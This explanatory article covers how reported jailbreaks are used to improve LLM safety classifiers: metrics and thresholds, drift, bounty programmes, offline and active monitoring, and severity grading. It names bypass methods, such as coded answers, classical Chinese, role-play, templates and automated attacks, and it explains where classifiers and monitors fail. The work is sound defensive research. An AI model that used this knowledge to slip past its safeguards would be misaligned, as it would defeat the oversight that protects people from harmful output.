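# How reported bypasses are used to improve the safety classifiers of large language models

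## Safety classifiers, bypasses and what happens after a report

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail, is a model or rule, separate from the main language model, that labels a request or an answer as allowed or blocked. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, place classifiers before the model, after it, or both. Someone who asks for help with a weapon or a fraud should then get a refusal. A bypass, more commonly called a jailbreak, is an input that gets harmful content past the safeguards. A universal bypass is a single technique that unblocks a class of harmful requests. When users, researchers or monitoring systems find a bypass, they can send the classifier's maintainers a bypass report, which records the input, the output and the conditions. The report starts a process that should enable the classifier to block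 the reported input and others like it.

Language models learn during training to refuse harmful requests. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for adding a separate classifier as a second safeguard. Changing how a model refuses requires changing its weights, the numbers that training sets, and that is expensive. Without a second safeguard, an attacker who gets around the model's refusals faces no further defense. A separate classifier can be far smaller than the model it guards, and its maintainers can replace it on their own schedule.

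### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most safety classifiers compute a score for each text and block the text if the score passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The researchers listed permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model generated training examples from the list, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the main model produces it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

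Some attackers got around this pair of classifiers by having the model answer in coded language, which seemed harmless when the answer was checked without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore switched to a classifier that checks the two together. To save money, they had a cheap classifier screen the traffic first and pass only some of it to an expensive one, about a tenth in one version. The cheap classifier can be a probe, a small classifier that takes the main model's internal activations as input instead of the text.

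No threshold perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The table shows invented counts for one classifier at two thresholds, assuming that 100 of 10,000 requests in a day are harmful.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked | 70 | 90 |
| Harmful, let through (false negatives) | 30 | 10 |
| Harmless, blocked (false positives) | 20 | 110 |
| Harmless, let through | 9,880 | 9,790 |
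| Recall | 70% | 90% |
| Precision | 78% | 45% |
| F1 | 74% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks: 70 of 100 at the higher threshold. The false negative rate is the remainder, 30%. Precision is the share of blocked requests that really were harmful, here 70 of 90. The false positive rate has a different denominator, all harmless requests, so 20 of 9,900. F1 combines recall and precision into one number:

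F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches 20 more harmful requests and wrongly blocks 90 more harmless ones. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on what the harmful requests could lead to. F1 is not enough to decide this, because it gives a missed request for a weapon recipe and a wrongly blocked chemistry question the same weight.

F1 also depends heavily on the mix of the test set. If the classifier at threshold 0.5 is tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, it still blocks 90 of the harmful ones and, at a false positive rate of 1.1%, about one harmless one. Its F1 rises from 60% to 94%, though the classifier hasn't changed. A high F1 on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how many innocent users a classifier will block in real traffic, where harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones.

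For this reason, operators often start by deciding how many harmless requests they can tolerate blocking. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. In a trial on Anthropic's own traffic, the finished system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of the rates of wrong blocks and missed attacks, with the largest weight on wrong blocks of ordinary requests. They were screening for cyberattacks, where a harmful request can look much like a defender's everyday question. An operator concerned with graver harms may accept more wrong blocks, as Anthropic does when it deliberately blocks some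 probably harmless requests as a safety margin.

### Two kinds of failure

Ming and colleagues divide the failures of a deployed classifier into two kinds. In the first, the classifier was trained on many plain-language requests for a harm but misses one written in classical Chinese, as a role-play scene or in mathematical notation. In the second, it misses a plainly worded request because nobody included that category of harm in its training. For example, a bank noticed that its guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling.

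That guardrail came from Sangfor, a security company in Shenzhen, and its old version both missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones. It blocked only 42.58% of the harmful requests about gambling. On role-play, it blocked 97.38% of the harmful requests but also 66.87% of the harmless ones, because the role-play form alone was enough to trigger it. Someone who looked only at recall would have noticed the gambling problem but missed the role-play one.

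Unfamiliar forms and new harms need different repairs. If the form is unfamiliar, the classifier needs examples of both harmful and harmless requests in that form, so that it learns to disregard the form itself. For a new harm, people must first decide what the classifier should block, for instance whether explaining the odds in poker counts as promoting gambling. New harms are also harder for developers to notice without outside reports. Software that looks for strange-looking text might flag a request in classical Chinese, but it is very unlikely to flag a polite question about betting sites.

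Much of classifiers' weakness on unfamiliar threats comes from missing training rather than limited capacity. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), nine off-the-shelf guardrails distinguished safe from unsafe content with 45% to 77% accuracy. After further training, eight of them reached 87% to 89%. The smallest of Meta's Llama Guard models in the comparison, with one billion parameters, rose from 45% to 88%, matching models eight times its size.

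### Drift

A classifier that isn't updated gets worse because the traffic it screens changes, a problem called drift. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes drift in systems that moderate online comments to users adopting coded language, turning to new targets and adapting to enforcement.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a bypass detector's performance declines over time. They assembled 3,900 bypass attempts and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. A detector that they retrained every week missed 0.3% over the whole period, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even though after the first month it was trained only on its own classifications, with no new human labels. The data are old, and many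 of the attempts are samples from a public website, drawn in proportion to users' votes. The experiment also assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or try to evade it, so a determined attacker could well cause a faster decline. Weekly self-training works only while attacks change gradually, because a classifier that mistakes a wholly new technique for harmless traffic will then train on that mistake.

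Xin and colleagues point out that abuse of one group can become much more common while the overall mix of words in the traffic barely changes. To catch this kind of drift, they track several signals, including the share of all comments that are toxic and get past the classifier. When a signal changes, they retrain on recent examples that the classifier is likely to get wrong. On DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers, this raised recall from 71% to 85%. On later comments from a source the classifier already knew, the gain was about three percentage points.

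The operator can also cause drift by updating the main model, because a probe depends on that model's internal activations. Companies replace their models often. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to block 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the main model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

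The probe's ability to rank prompts barely changed. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and it moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons. Ranking can stay the same while refusals of harmless prompts increase. Adding 0.2 to every score, for example, preserves the order but moves every harmless prompt that was within 0.2 below the threshold above it. A maintainer who checks only the ranking would therefore miss that one harmless user in seven gets a refusal.

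It is unclear how common this is. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons in the study's first phase but in only two of nine in the second, and the phases differed in too many ways to tell what caused the gap. Fixing the problem takes little work, though. Shire and Kim scored stored harmless prompts with the new model and used the scores to set a new threshold, which returned the false positive rate to its target in all nine first-phase cases without new labels. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, also repaired most episodes of drift without retraining the classifier. They added a layer that estimates when a verdict is likely to be wrong, and updated only that layer.

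### How a repair differs from a software patch

People who want better reporting of bypasses often take software security as their model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute did so when they welcomed bounty programmes for bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Google, however, excludes bypasses from its bounty programme for flaws in AI products and asks users to report them through the products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google argues in part that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, arguing that defenders can sometimes use a few examples to block a whole class of bypasses.

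Good evidence supports their objection. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave several defences one example of each of six attack strategies. The best defence, a retrained classifier, cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain harmful content) by 99.6% on further attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered variants. This is fast and effective, but it is not the same as a patch.

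A programmer can usually fix a bug by changing the faulty lines, then show that the old exploit no longer works. A learned classifier can't be fixed this way because all its weights together produce every score, and training that raises the score of one kind of request will change the scores of others. The fix can also be partial, since a cut of 93.6% still leaves some of the variants working. A text rule is closer to a patch because a person can read and delete it, but in tests by Peng and colleagues, text rules lost much more of their effect on altered variants than the retrained classifier did.

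Updates to Sangfor's guardrail also changed its performance on an attack they did not target. Ming and colleagues tested every version on LogicBreak, a published attack that hides requests in logical notation. An update aimed at classical Chinese raised the F1 score on LogicBreak from 71.47 to 78.20, and the next update, aimed at misinformation about territorial claims, lowered it to 70.80. Some of the change may be due to chance, because the team trains each version afresh from the same base model and results vary between training runs.

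Every defence that Peng and colleagues tried raised refusals of harmless requests at least slightly. After retraining the classifier, they reset its threshold to keep refusals at the old rate. A new threshold can change the verdict on any request whose score is close to it, including requests unrelated to the reported bypass.

### The loop from report to release

After a bypass report arrives, the maintainers try to reproduce it by submitting the same input under the same conditions, because a bypass that worked once may have worked by chance. They grade how serious it is, then update the classifier to detect it by adding a text rule or a stored example, changing a written policy, or training new weights. They test the new version on fresh examples of the technique and on cases that the old version handled correctly. If it passes, they release it, monitor live traffic, and handle any problem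 they find as a new report. When people at Sangfor did all this by hand, each new threat took them from a few days to a couple of weeks.

A hypothetical hobby forum has a chat assistant with a filter against promoting gambling. A moderator reports that the assistant wrote an invitation to a "prediction evening" with "entry tokens", which was plainly a betting night. The maintainers send the same request ten times, and it gets past the filter nine times. They rate the case as minor in harm but easy to copy. They then write about two hundred variants with other euphemisms, along with similar but harmless requests, such as ones about a quiz night, a charity raffle and advice on quitting betting, and retrain the filter on all of them. The new version catches most euphemisms that weren't in its training data, but it also blocks an announcement for a school tombola that the old version allowed.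 The maintainers add more examples of harmless prize draws and retrain the filter. This version passes their tests, and they deploy it. Six weeks later, monitoring shows a cluster of messages about "forecast clubs", and a moderator files a new report.

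## Collecting bypass reports and finding the bypasses nobody reports

The hobby forum learned of its bypass because a moderator noticed the betting night and knew whom to tell. Bypasses often go unreported. The only person who sees a harmful answer may be the one who wanted it, and a researcher who wants to report a bypass may have nowhere to send the report. Maintainers therefore gather reports from several groups of people and search their own traffic for bypasses that nobody has reported.

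### Where reports come from

Ordinary users can flag a bad answer inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's version, which lets a user label an answer as offensive or unsafe, or as a harmful action. They got no acknowledgement and found nowhere to describe the method that had produced the answer. Flags like these probably work best for answers that upset someone who hadn't asked for anything harmful, because a user who worked to get a harmful answer has no reason to flag it.

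Business customers know what their own rules forbid and see how a classifier handles their own users. For example, a bank noticed gambling requests getting past Sangfor's guardrail, which a general tester might never have tried. But a customer sees only its own traffic, and few banks employ anyone who would recognise a technique that works across many products.

Outside evaluators look for such techniques, often before a model's release. FAR.AI, a non-profit that Gleave leads, does this for several developers. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Governments also want to take part in this testing, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised designated government partners earlier access to some future models. Evaluators tend to concentrate on a few grave harms, so they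 are unlikely to find the gambling problem. They also can't force developers to fix what they find. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are and set their own timetables.

Internal testers can run far more attempts than anyone outside the company. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes a test in which staff applied many known bypass techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of the resulting test cases, of which there were about 10,000. This is a strong result against known techniques, but it is little evidence of how the classifiers would handle a technique that nobody at the company has thought of.

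Developers learn of some bypasses second-hand. Anthropic pays specialist firms to watch public forums and black markets for universal bypasses, and for leaked access keys belonging to customers it has exempted from the classifiers. Anthropic (2025) also accepts reports from people who have seen a universal bypass for biological threats posted on social media.

### What a usable report contains

Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to it. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow bypass, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Maintainers can do little with a spoken description because they can't run it against the classifier. A usable report gives them the following:

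| Field | Why the maintainers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact input, with earlier messages and files | A small change in wording can change the score, and the bypass may lie in an earlier message |
| Exact output | It shows whether the answer was harmful or merely not a refusal |
| Product, model version and date | The operator may have changed the model or the classifier since |
| Settings, such as the operator's standing instructions and the degree of randomness | The same input can give a different answer under other settings |
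| Number of tries and number of successes | One success may have been luck |
| Which safeguard failed, if known | The main model's refusal and the classifier need different repairs |
| Who else knows | A public bypass is more urgent than a private one |

The number of tries matters because a screenshot of one success could come from a weak technique or a strong one. A technique that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, announced in March 2026, sets a minimum success rate of 50% for reports of text that hijacks another person's AI agent, a system that acts on the user's behalf (OpenAI, 2026).

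It isn't always obvious from a bypass report which safeguard failed. The user may have gotten the main model to answer a request it would normally refuse, or gotten a dangerous answer past a separate classifier. If the classifier was never meant to block that kind of content, its maintainers may have to decide whether it should before they can train it on the report.

Most users don't know the model version or the settings, and a form that requires them will discourage people from reporting. Software can supply these details instead. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute recommend unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing. Maintainers can use an ID to look up the whole conversation in their logs, if they have kept it.

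Companies also use money to get better reports. Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws pays nothing for a report with too little detail to reproduce the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), OpenAI pays more for high-quality security reports because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the flaw and see when an attacker could exploit it.

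### Opening a programme

The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, a blog post written with the NCSC in September 2025, considers how far software security methods apply to bypasses. The two agencies proposed principles for Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes, which pay for reports, and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes, which provide a way to submit them. They started from the NCSC's existing advice on software flaws. The NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit* recommends a dedicated email address or web form so that reports reach the people who can help fix the problem.

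Before a developer opens either kind of programme, the agencies want it to define a clear scope, review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds. They also warn that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work. Rowe says in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a developer first needs mature security management and a working disclosure process, because it might otherwise mishandle the reports it receives.

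Two cases suggest why they put triage, the sorting of reports by validity and urgency, before the launch. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal bypass to the safety address of xAI, the developer of Grok, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. By his account, he received only an automated reply. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports, some written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Without triage, a company's staff could be reading worthless reports while a serious one waits.

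The agencies left open how much programmes should pay, how public they should be, and how companies should cooperate on bypasses that work on several companies' models. Parsons (2026) discussed openness and incentives in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, written on behalf of Intigriti, which runs bounty programmes for others.

### What the programmes accept

OpenAI made its Safety Bug Bounty public but left bypasses out of its scope. The programme covers hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions and bans. Examples of bypass results that don't qualify are rude language and information that anyone can find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix, though that condition suits software bugs better than classifier errors.

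OpenAI runs private campaigns for certain harms. In July 2026, it turned its campaign on biological risks into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal bypass to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is similar, offering up to $35,000 for a new universal bypass that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted participants see the questions and get free access to the newest model with its live classifiers in place.

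| Programme | What qualifies | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls; bypasses generally excluded | Public |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | A universal bypass that defeats a set biosafety challenge | $50,000, with smaller awards possible; application and non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | A universal bypass of the classifiers that gives detailed help with biological threats | Up to $35,000, on a sliding scale; application and non-disclosure agreement |

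Both bypass programmes in the table reward bypasses that work on many questions within one field. That fits the threat Anthropic had in mind, a person without expert training who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. But it gives participants little reason to report a bypass that works on only one question, and no reason to look for bypasses that allow fraud or harassment. The reports will therefore cover some parts of the classifier much more thoroughly than others.

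The non-disclosure agreements keep a working bypass from the public while the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that purpose but object that the agreements have no end date. Anthropic's participants may not discuss even a resolved bypass without the company's consent. It is unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Looser terms are possible, since Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 requires no such agreement.

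A researcher who won't sign, or who isn't accepted, has few other ways to report a bypass. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes. They want an independent clearing house that would take in reports, grade them and pass them to every affected developer. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released an early version of the intake, a tool called FLARE-AI. It sends reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated repairs of software flaws between companies since 1988, though developers can still decline to engage.

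### What bounties and challenges have found

Anthropic published detailed results from a public challenge to bypass an earlier set of classifiers for chemical weapons. It gave participants eight harmful questions and told them how well each answer scored against a marking guide. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. After the first seven questions, each of them needed at least three more hours for the last.

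A technique that works on one question often needs a lot of adjustment before it works on the next. The participants had help that a criminal would lack, because a grader told them when an answer was good enough. However, the classifiers that Anthropic later deployed were smaller than the ones tested and had a lower target for false positives, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be easier to bypass.

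Less is known about the continuing programmes. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its bounty and other testing had revealed a small number of potentially effective bypasses, and that it had a remedy for each, but it did not give the number. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house to publish how many bypasses it receives, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them, which would let outsiders check such statements.

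The definition of success in a bypass search matters, because a search for universal bypasses may miss many narrow ones. Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on it in a bounty and found no universal bypass, according to Value the Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model*. Within days of the launch, the government alleged a narrow bypass, which is consistent with the bounty's result.

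### Who does not report

Anthropic calculated in 2025 that its top reward, then $26,000, came to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours. Only people who succeed earn that rate, and they can't know beforehand that they will. In the public challenge, only about 1% of those who passed the first question finished the set. Ordinary security research can pay better. OpenAI now offers up to $172,000, bonuses included, for an exceptional security flaw, more than three times its reward for a universal biological bypass.

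Anthropic also compares its rewards with what criminals would pay for a bypass. Its threat intelligence firms look for universal bypasses on sale, and the company has said that it may raise its payments if the market price turns out to be higher. Higher payments could persuade a hunter who would sell a bypass to any buyer, but they won't persuade someone who needs to use it. For example, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in bypass techniques to help them plan attacks and design explosives.

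Selection bias makes bypass reports over-represent techniques popular with people who are willing to report them. Suppose that hobbyists use one technique in 1,000 conversations and report 2% of them, while fraudsters use another in 1,000 conversations and report none. The maintainers receive 20 reports, all about the hobbyists' technique. They retrain the classifier to block that technique, and the reports stop. The problem then appears solved, although the fraudsters are still using their technique.

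A fall in reports can also mean that people have given up on reporting. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on Hacker News complained about its non-disclosure agreement, and one wrote that the work suited their interests but the agreement was a lot to ask. A few comments can't establish how many capable people stay away, but they are a reason not to treat the number of reports as a measure of the number of bypasses.

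### Offline monitoring

An operator can find unreported bypasses by checking past conversations with a stronger classifier than the one that screens live traffic. The live classifier has to decide while the user waits and use little enough compute to run on all traffic. An offline classifier runs after the conversation, so it doesn't have these limits. Anthropic uses such monitoring to look for bypasses in actual use and to estimate how often people discover them.

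When the offline classifier flags a conversation that the live one allowed, the operator has a candidate bypass report. The log already contains the exact input and output, and can also include the model version and settings. But it can't show who else knows the technique, and by then the harmful answer has already reached the user. Both classifiers may also miss a technique if the developer trained them on the same examples and none of those examples used it.

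A bounty lets the operator measure how well its monitoring catches bypasses. Participants attack the system with permission and from known accounts, so the operator can check which of their successful bypasses the monitoring catches. Anthropic lists this among the aims of its programme. But the measurement is representative only to the extent that participants behave like malicious users. A criminal who spreads a few questions over many accounts may be harder to spot than a bounty hunter working through a fixed list.

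In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal bypasses to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. To check that estimate, the company must learn of each bypass soon after it appears, because it will otherwise count days when an unnoticed bypass worked as safe.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Monitoring produces far more conversations than people can label. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet and colleagues tested whether a detector, a language model with three billion parameters, could label them itself.

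The researchers needed data in time order, and companies don't share their users' conversations. So they took 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on templates, the reusable parts of bypasses, with a gap for the harmful request. They kept 76 templates and drew ten for each day to simulate attackers' choices. On average, half the draws favoured templates with the most votes, as a novice might, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. This gave about 3,000 of the 3,900 attempts. The other 900 came from forum posts they had relabelled, mostly by hand, because the original labels were poor. They gave each template a different harmful request so that the detector could not succeed by memorising requests.

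The harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of real chats. The researchers examined 1,200 suspicious prompts in it and found 54 bypass attempts that nobody had labelled as such.

The researchers used human labels for the first month. After that, each week's detector labelled all the new prompts, and they trained its successor on the whole collection as if those labels were correct. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, a detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of bypass attempts over the full period. Self-labelling cut this to 0.3%, which matched a detector retrained each week on correct labels for every prompt.

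This is a striking result for a method that needs no labelling, though the dataset makes detection easier. Three-quarters of the attempts reuse 76 templates with different requests inserted, so a detector that recognises one template can catch many attempts.

The method also turned out to be fragile. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Set-up | Never retrained | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on correct labels |
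|---|---|---|---|
| One month of human labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of human labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of human labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One month of human labels, weekly retraining of a final layer only | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In the last three rows, the detector retrained on its own labels did slightly worse than the one that was not retrained. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about also lowered recall to 97.8%. The researchers ran each of these variants once, and the unretrained detector's result varied by about two percentage points between runs, so the slightly lower results may be due to chance. The gap between retraining on the detector's own labels and on correct labels is less likely to be due to chance, because results with correct labels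 barely varied in the main experiment.

Scattered labelling errors do limited damage because correct labels on similar prompts outweigh them, but consistent errors reinforce themselves. Suppose 100 prompts in one week use a new technique and the detector recognises 30. It then adds those 30 to the training data as bypasses and the other 70 as harmless. The next version is trained on mostly mislabelled examples of the technique and will probably recognise fewer than 30. If the first version had recognised 80, retraining would probably have raised the number. False positives can also reinforce themselves. If a detector labels harmless role-play as an attack, the version trained on those labels will block more role-play.

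The detector's statistics won't reveal the problem, since each new version's outputs match the labels it learned from. People have to check some of the labels, including those on prompts the detector passed with high confidence. A random sample may not be enough. If one prompt in 10,000 is an undetected bypass, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

### Recognising a bypass by its effect

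Piet and colleagues therefore built a second method, active monitoring, which ignores what a bypass looks like and tests what it does. It has three steps:

1. A moderation service checks the main model's answers, and only conversations with a harmful answer go further. This keeps the cost down.
2. A language model separates the suspected template from the harmful request inside it. It did this correctly 95% of the time.
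3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and sends each to a small test model. The ten requests cover ten kinds of harm, and the test model normally refuses them. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the template a bypass.

Counting kinds of harm instead of harmful answers rules out an important false alarm. A long violent story may lead the test model to continue the story no matter which request the system inserts. All ten answers are then harmful in the same way, which shows that the text doesn't make the model comply with other requests.

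At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the bypasses that had obtained a harmful answer. The self-trained detector did better on these familiar attacks, but active monitoring did better on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that were absent from the training data. Active monitoring caught 51% of the AutoDAN attempts that obtained harmful answers and 79% of the GCG ones, compared with 10% and 14% for the detector.

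The method misses bypasses written for a single request, because they fail on the other ten. It also has trouble separating the template from the request when part of the input is nonsense. The first step depends on recognising a harmful answer, so the coded answers that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers might well get past this check too. The method would also miss a bypass that works on the operator's model but not on the small test model.

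Active monitoring still looks useful as a supplement to the detector. Of the bypasses that the detector missed, 57% had obtained a harmful answer, and active monitoring could catch three-quarters of those. The researchers suggest that analysts review the bypasses it finds and add new techniques to the detector's training data. They advise against using it to retrain a classifier without human review because of its false positives. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean 10,000 false alarms daily.

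## Reproducing a report and grading how serious it is

A bypass report may describe a serious weakness, a fluke or an answer that would help nobody. Maintainers triage reports to tell these apart. They rerun the input, check the answer, compare it with what an attacker could get elsewhere, and try the technique on other requests. They also look for earlier reports of the same technique before deciding whether to change anything.

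### Running the input again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal on the first try and a harmful answer on the second. A few failed attempts to reproduce a bypass are therefore weak evidence that it doesn't work. If a technique works one time in ten, ten tries will all fail 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and thirty tries will all fail about 4% of the time. Repeating the input also lets the maintainers estimate the success rate. A bypass that needs dozens of tries is less dangerous than one that works on the first, partly because every blocked try gives the operator another chance to notice the user.

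An operator can change a classifier without changing the model, as seconds0 warns in a small test of Claude Fable 5's classifier. If a reported input doesn't get past the classifier today, the maintainers should try it on the version that was live on the date of the report. If it worked then, an unrelated update may have blocked it by accident, and the next update could let it through again. Anthropic requires Fable 5's customers to let it store their data for 30 days so that it can investigate bypasses, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

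It also matters which model answered. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the product notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A user who misses the notice could report Opus 4.8's answer as a bypass of Fable 5, even though the classifier worked as intended.

### Checking whether the answer would help anyone

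An answer can look harmful but be useless to an attacker. The model may agree to explain how to make a weapon and then offer only generalities, or confidently give instructions that wouldn't work. An automated grader that only checks for a refusal or for alarming words counts both as successful bypasses. Maintainers can judge answers better by first listing what a useful answer would have to contain and then checking for each item. For many harms, this requires someone who knows the field.

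Claims about software flaws are easier to check, because a tester can run the code on an isolated machine. Suppose a model lists twenty flaws in a program, but only two are real. An expert could pick out the two, but a novice would waste time on the other eighteen. Anthropic therefore gives a bypass a lower grade if the attacker needs expertise to sort the good outputs from the bad.

Counting only complete answers causes the opposite error, since a partial answer can also help an attacker. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) tested three leading models and found that a yes-or-no success rate of 22.6% understated how vulnerable they were. A second opinion helps with both errors. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, every apparent success was judged again.

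### Comparing the answer with what is already available

The maintainers then send the request, without the bypass, to weaker models that anyone can use. They also check whether search engines and ordinary tools give the same help. If the same help is available from these sources, blocking the answer on one model protects very few people.

This comparison can easily be unfair. A weaker model may spot a flaw when a tester gives it the right file, yet never find the same flaw on its own in a large program. A test that gives both models the same short extract would hide that difference. The number of tries also matters, because a model that finds the flaw once in fifty attempts is much less useful to someone who can't tell which attempt was right.

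The result also goes out of date. An advanced cyber capability may later become common defensive practice, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out. Maintainers should therefore date their comparisons and repeat them if they reopen a case.

This moving baseline can hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose several developers each release a model slightly more capable than the last, and each compares bypasses of its own model with what the others already offer. Every bypass will seem to add little, even as attackers' tools steadily improve. A developer can use the comparison to judge how much one repair would achieve, but a government can't use it to judge whether the industry as a whole has become more dangerous.

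### Trying other requests and merging duplicates

To find out how much a technique unblocks, the maintainers separate it from the harmful request, a step Piet and colleagues automated, and apply it to other requests. These should include some similar to the original and some about quite different harms. A technique may work for one software flaw and fail for every other. If it also works for malware and fraud, the problem is much larger, and they may need to involve the maintainers of other classifiers.

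This test also helps identify duplicates. Two reports can involve the same technique with different wording, or the same request with unrelated techniques. Maintainers should group reports by technique, because one change may then fix the whole group. If they count every report separately, a trick that fifty people copied from one forum post can push a rarer and more dangerous one down the queue.

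When maintainers merge reports of the same technique, they should keep each one as another example for training or testing. They should also record who found the technique independently, because three strangers discovering it within a week is good evidence that a criminal could discover it too.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Security teams have long graded software flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Bypasses had no agreed equivalent. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber bypasses, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is working on the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The project gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive security work.

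The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each step up to mean several times the danger. Graders score a bypass on four axes:

| Axis | What the grader asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models give the same help | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
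| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work is it to turn a known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

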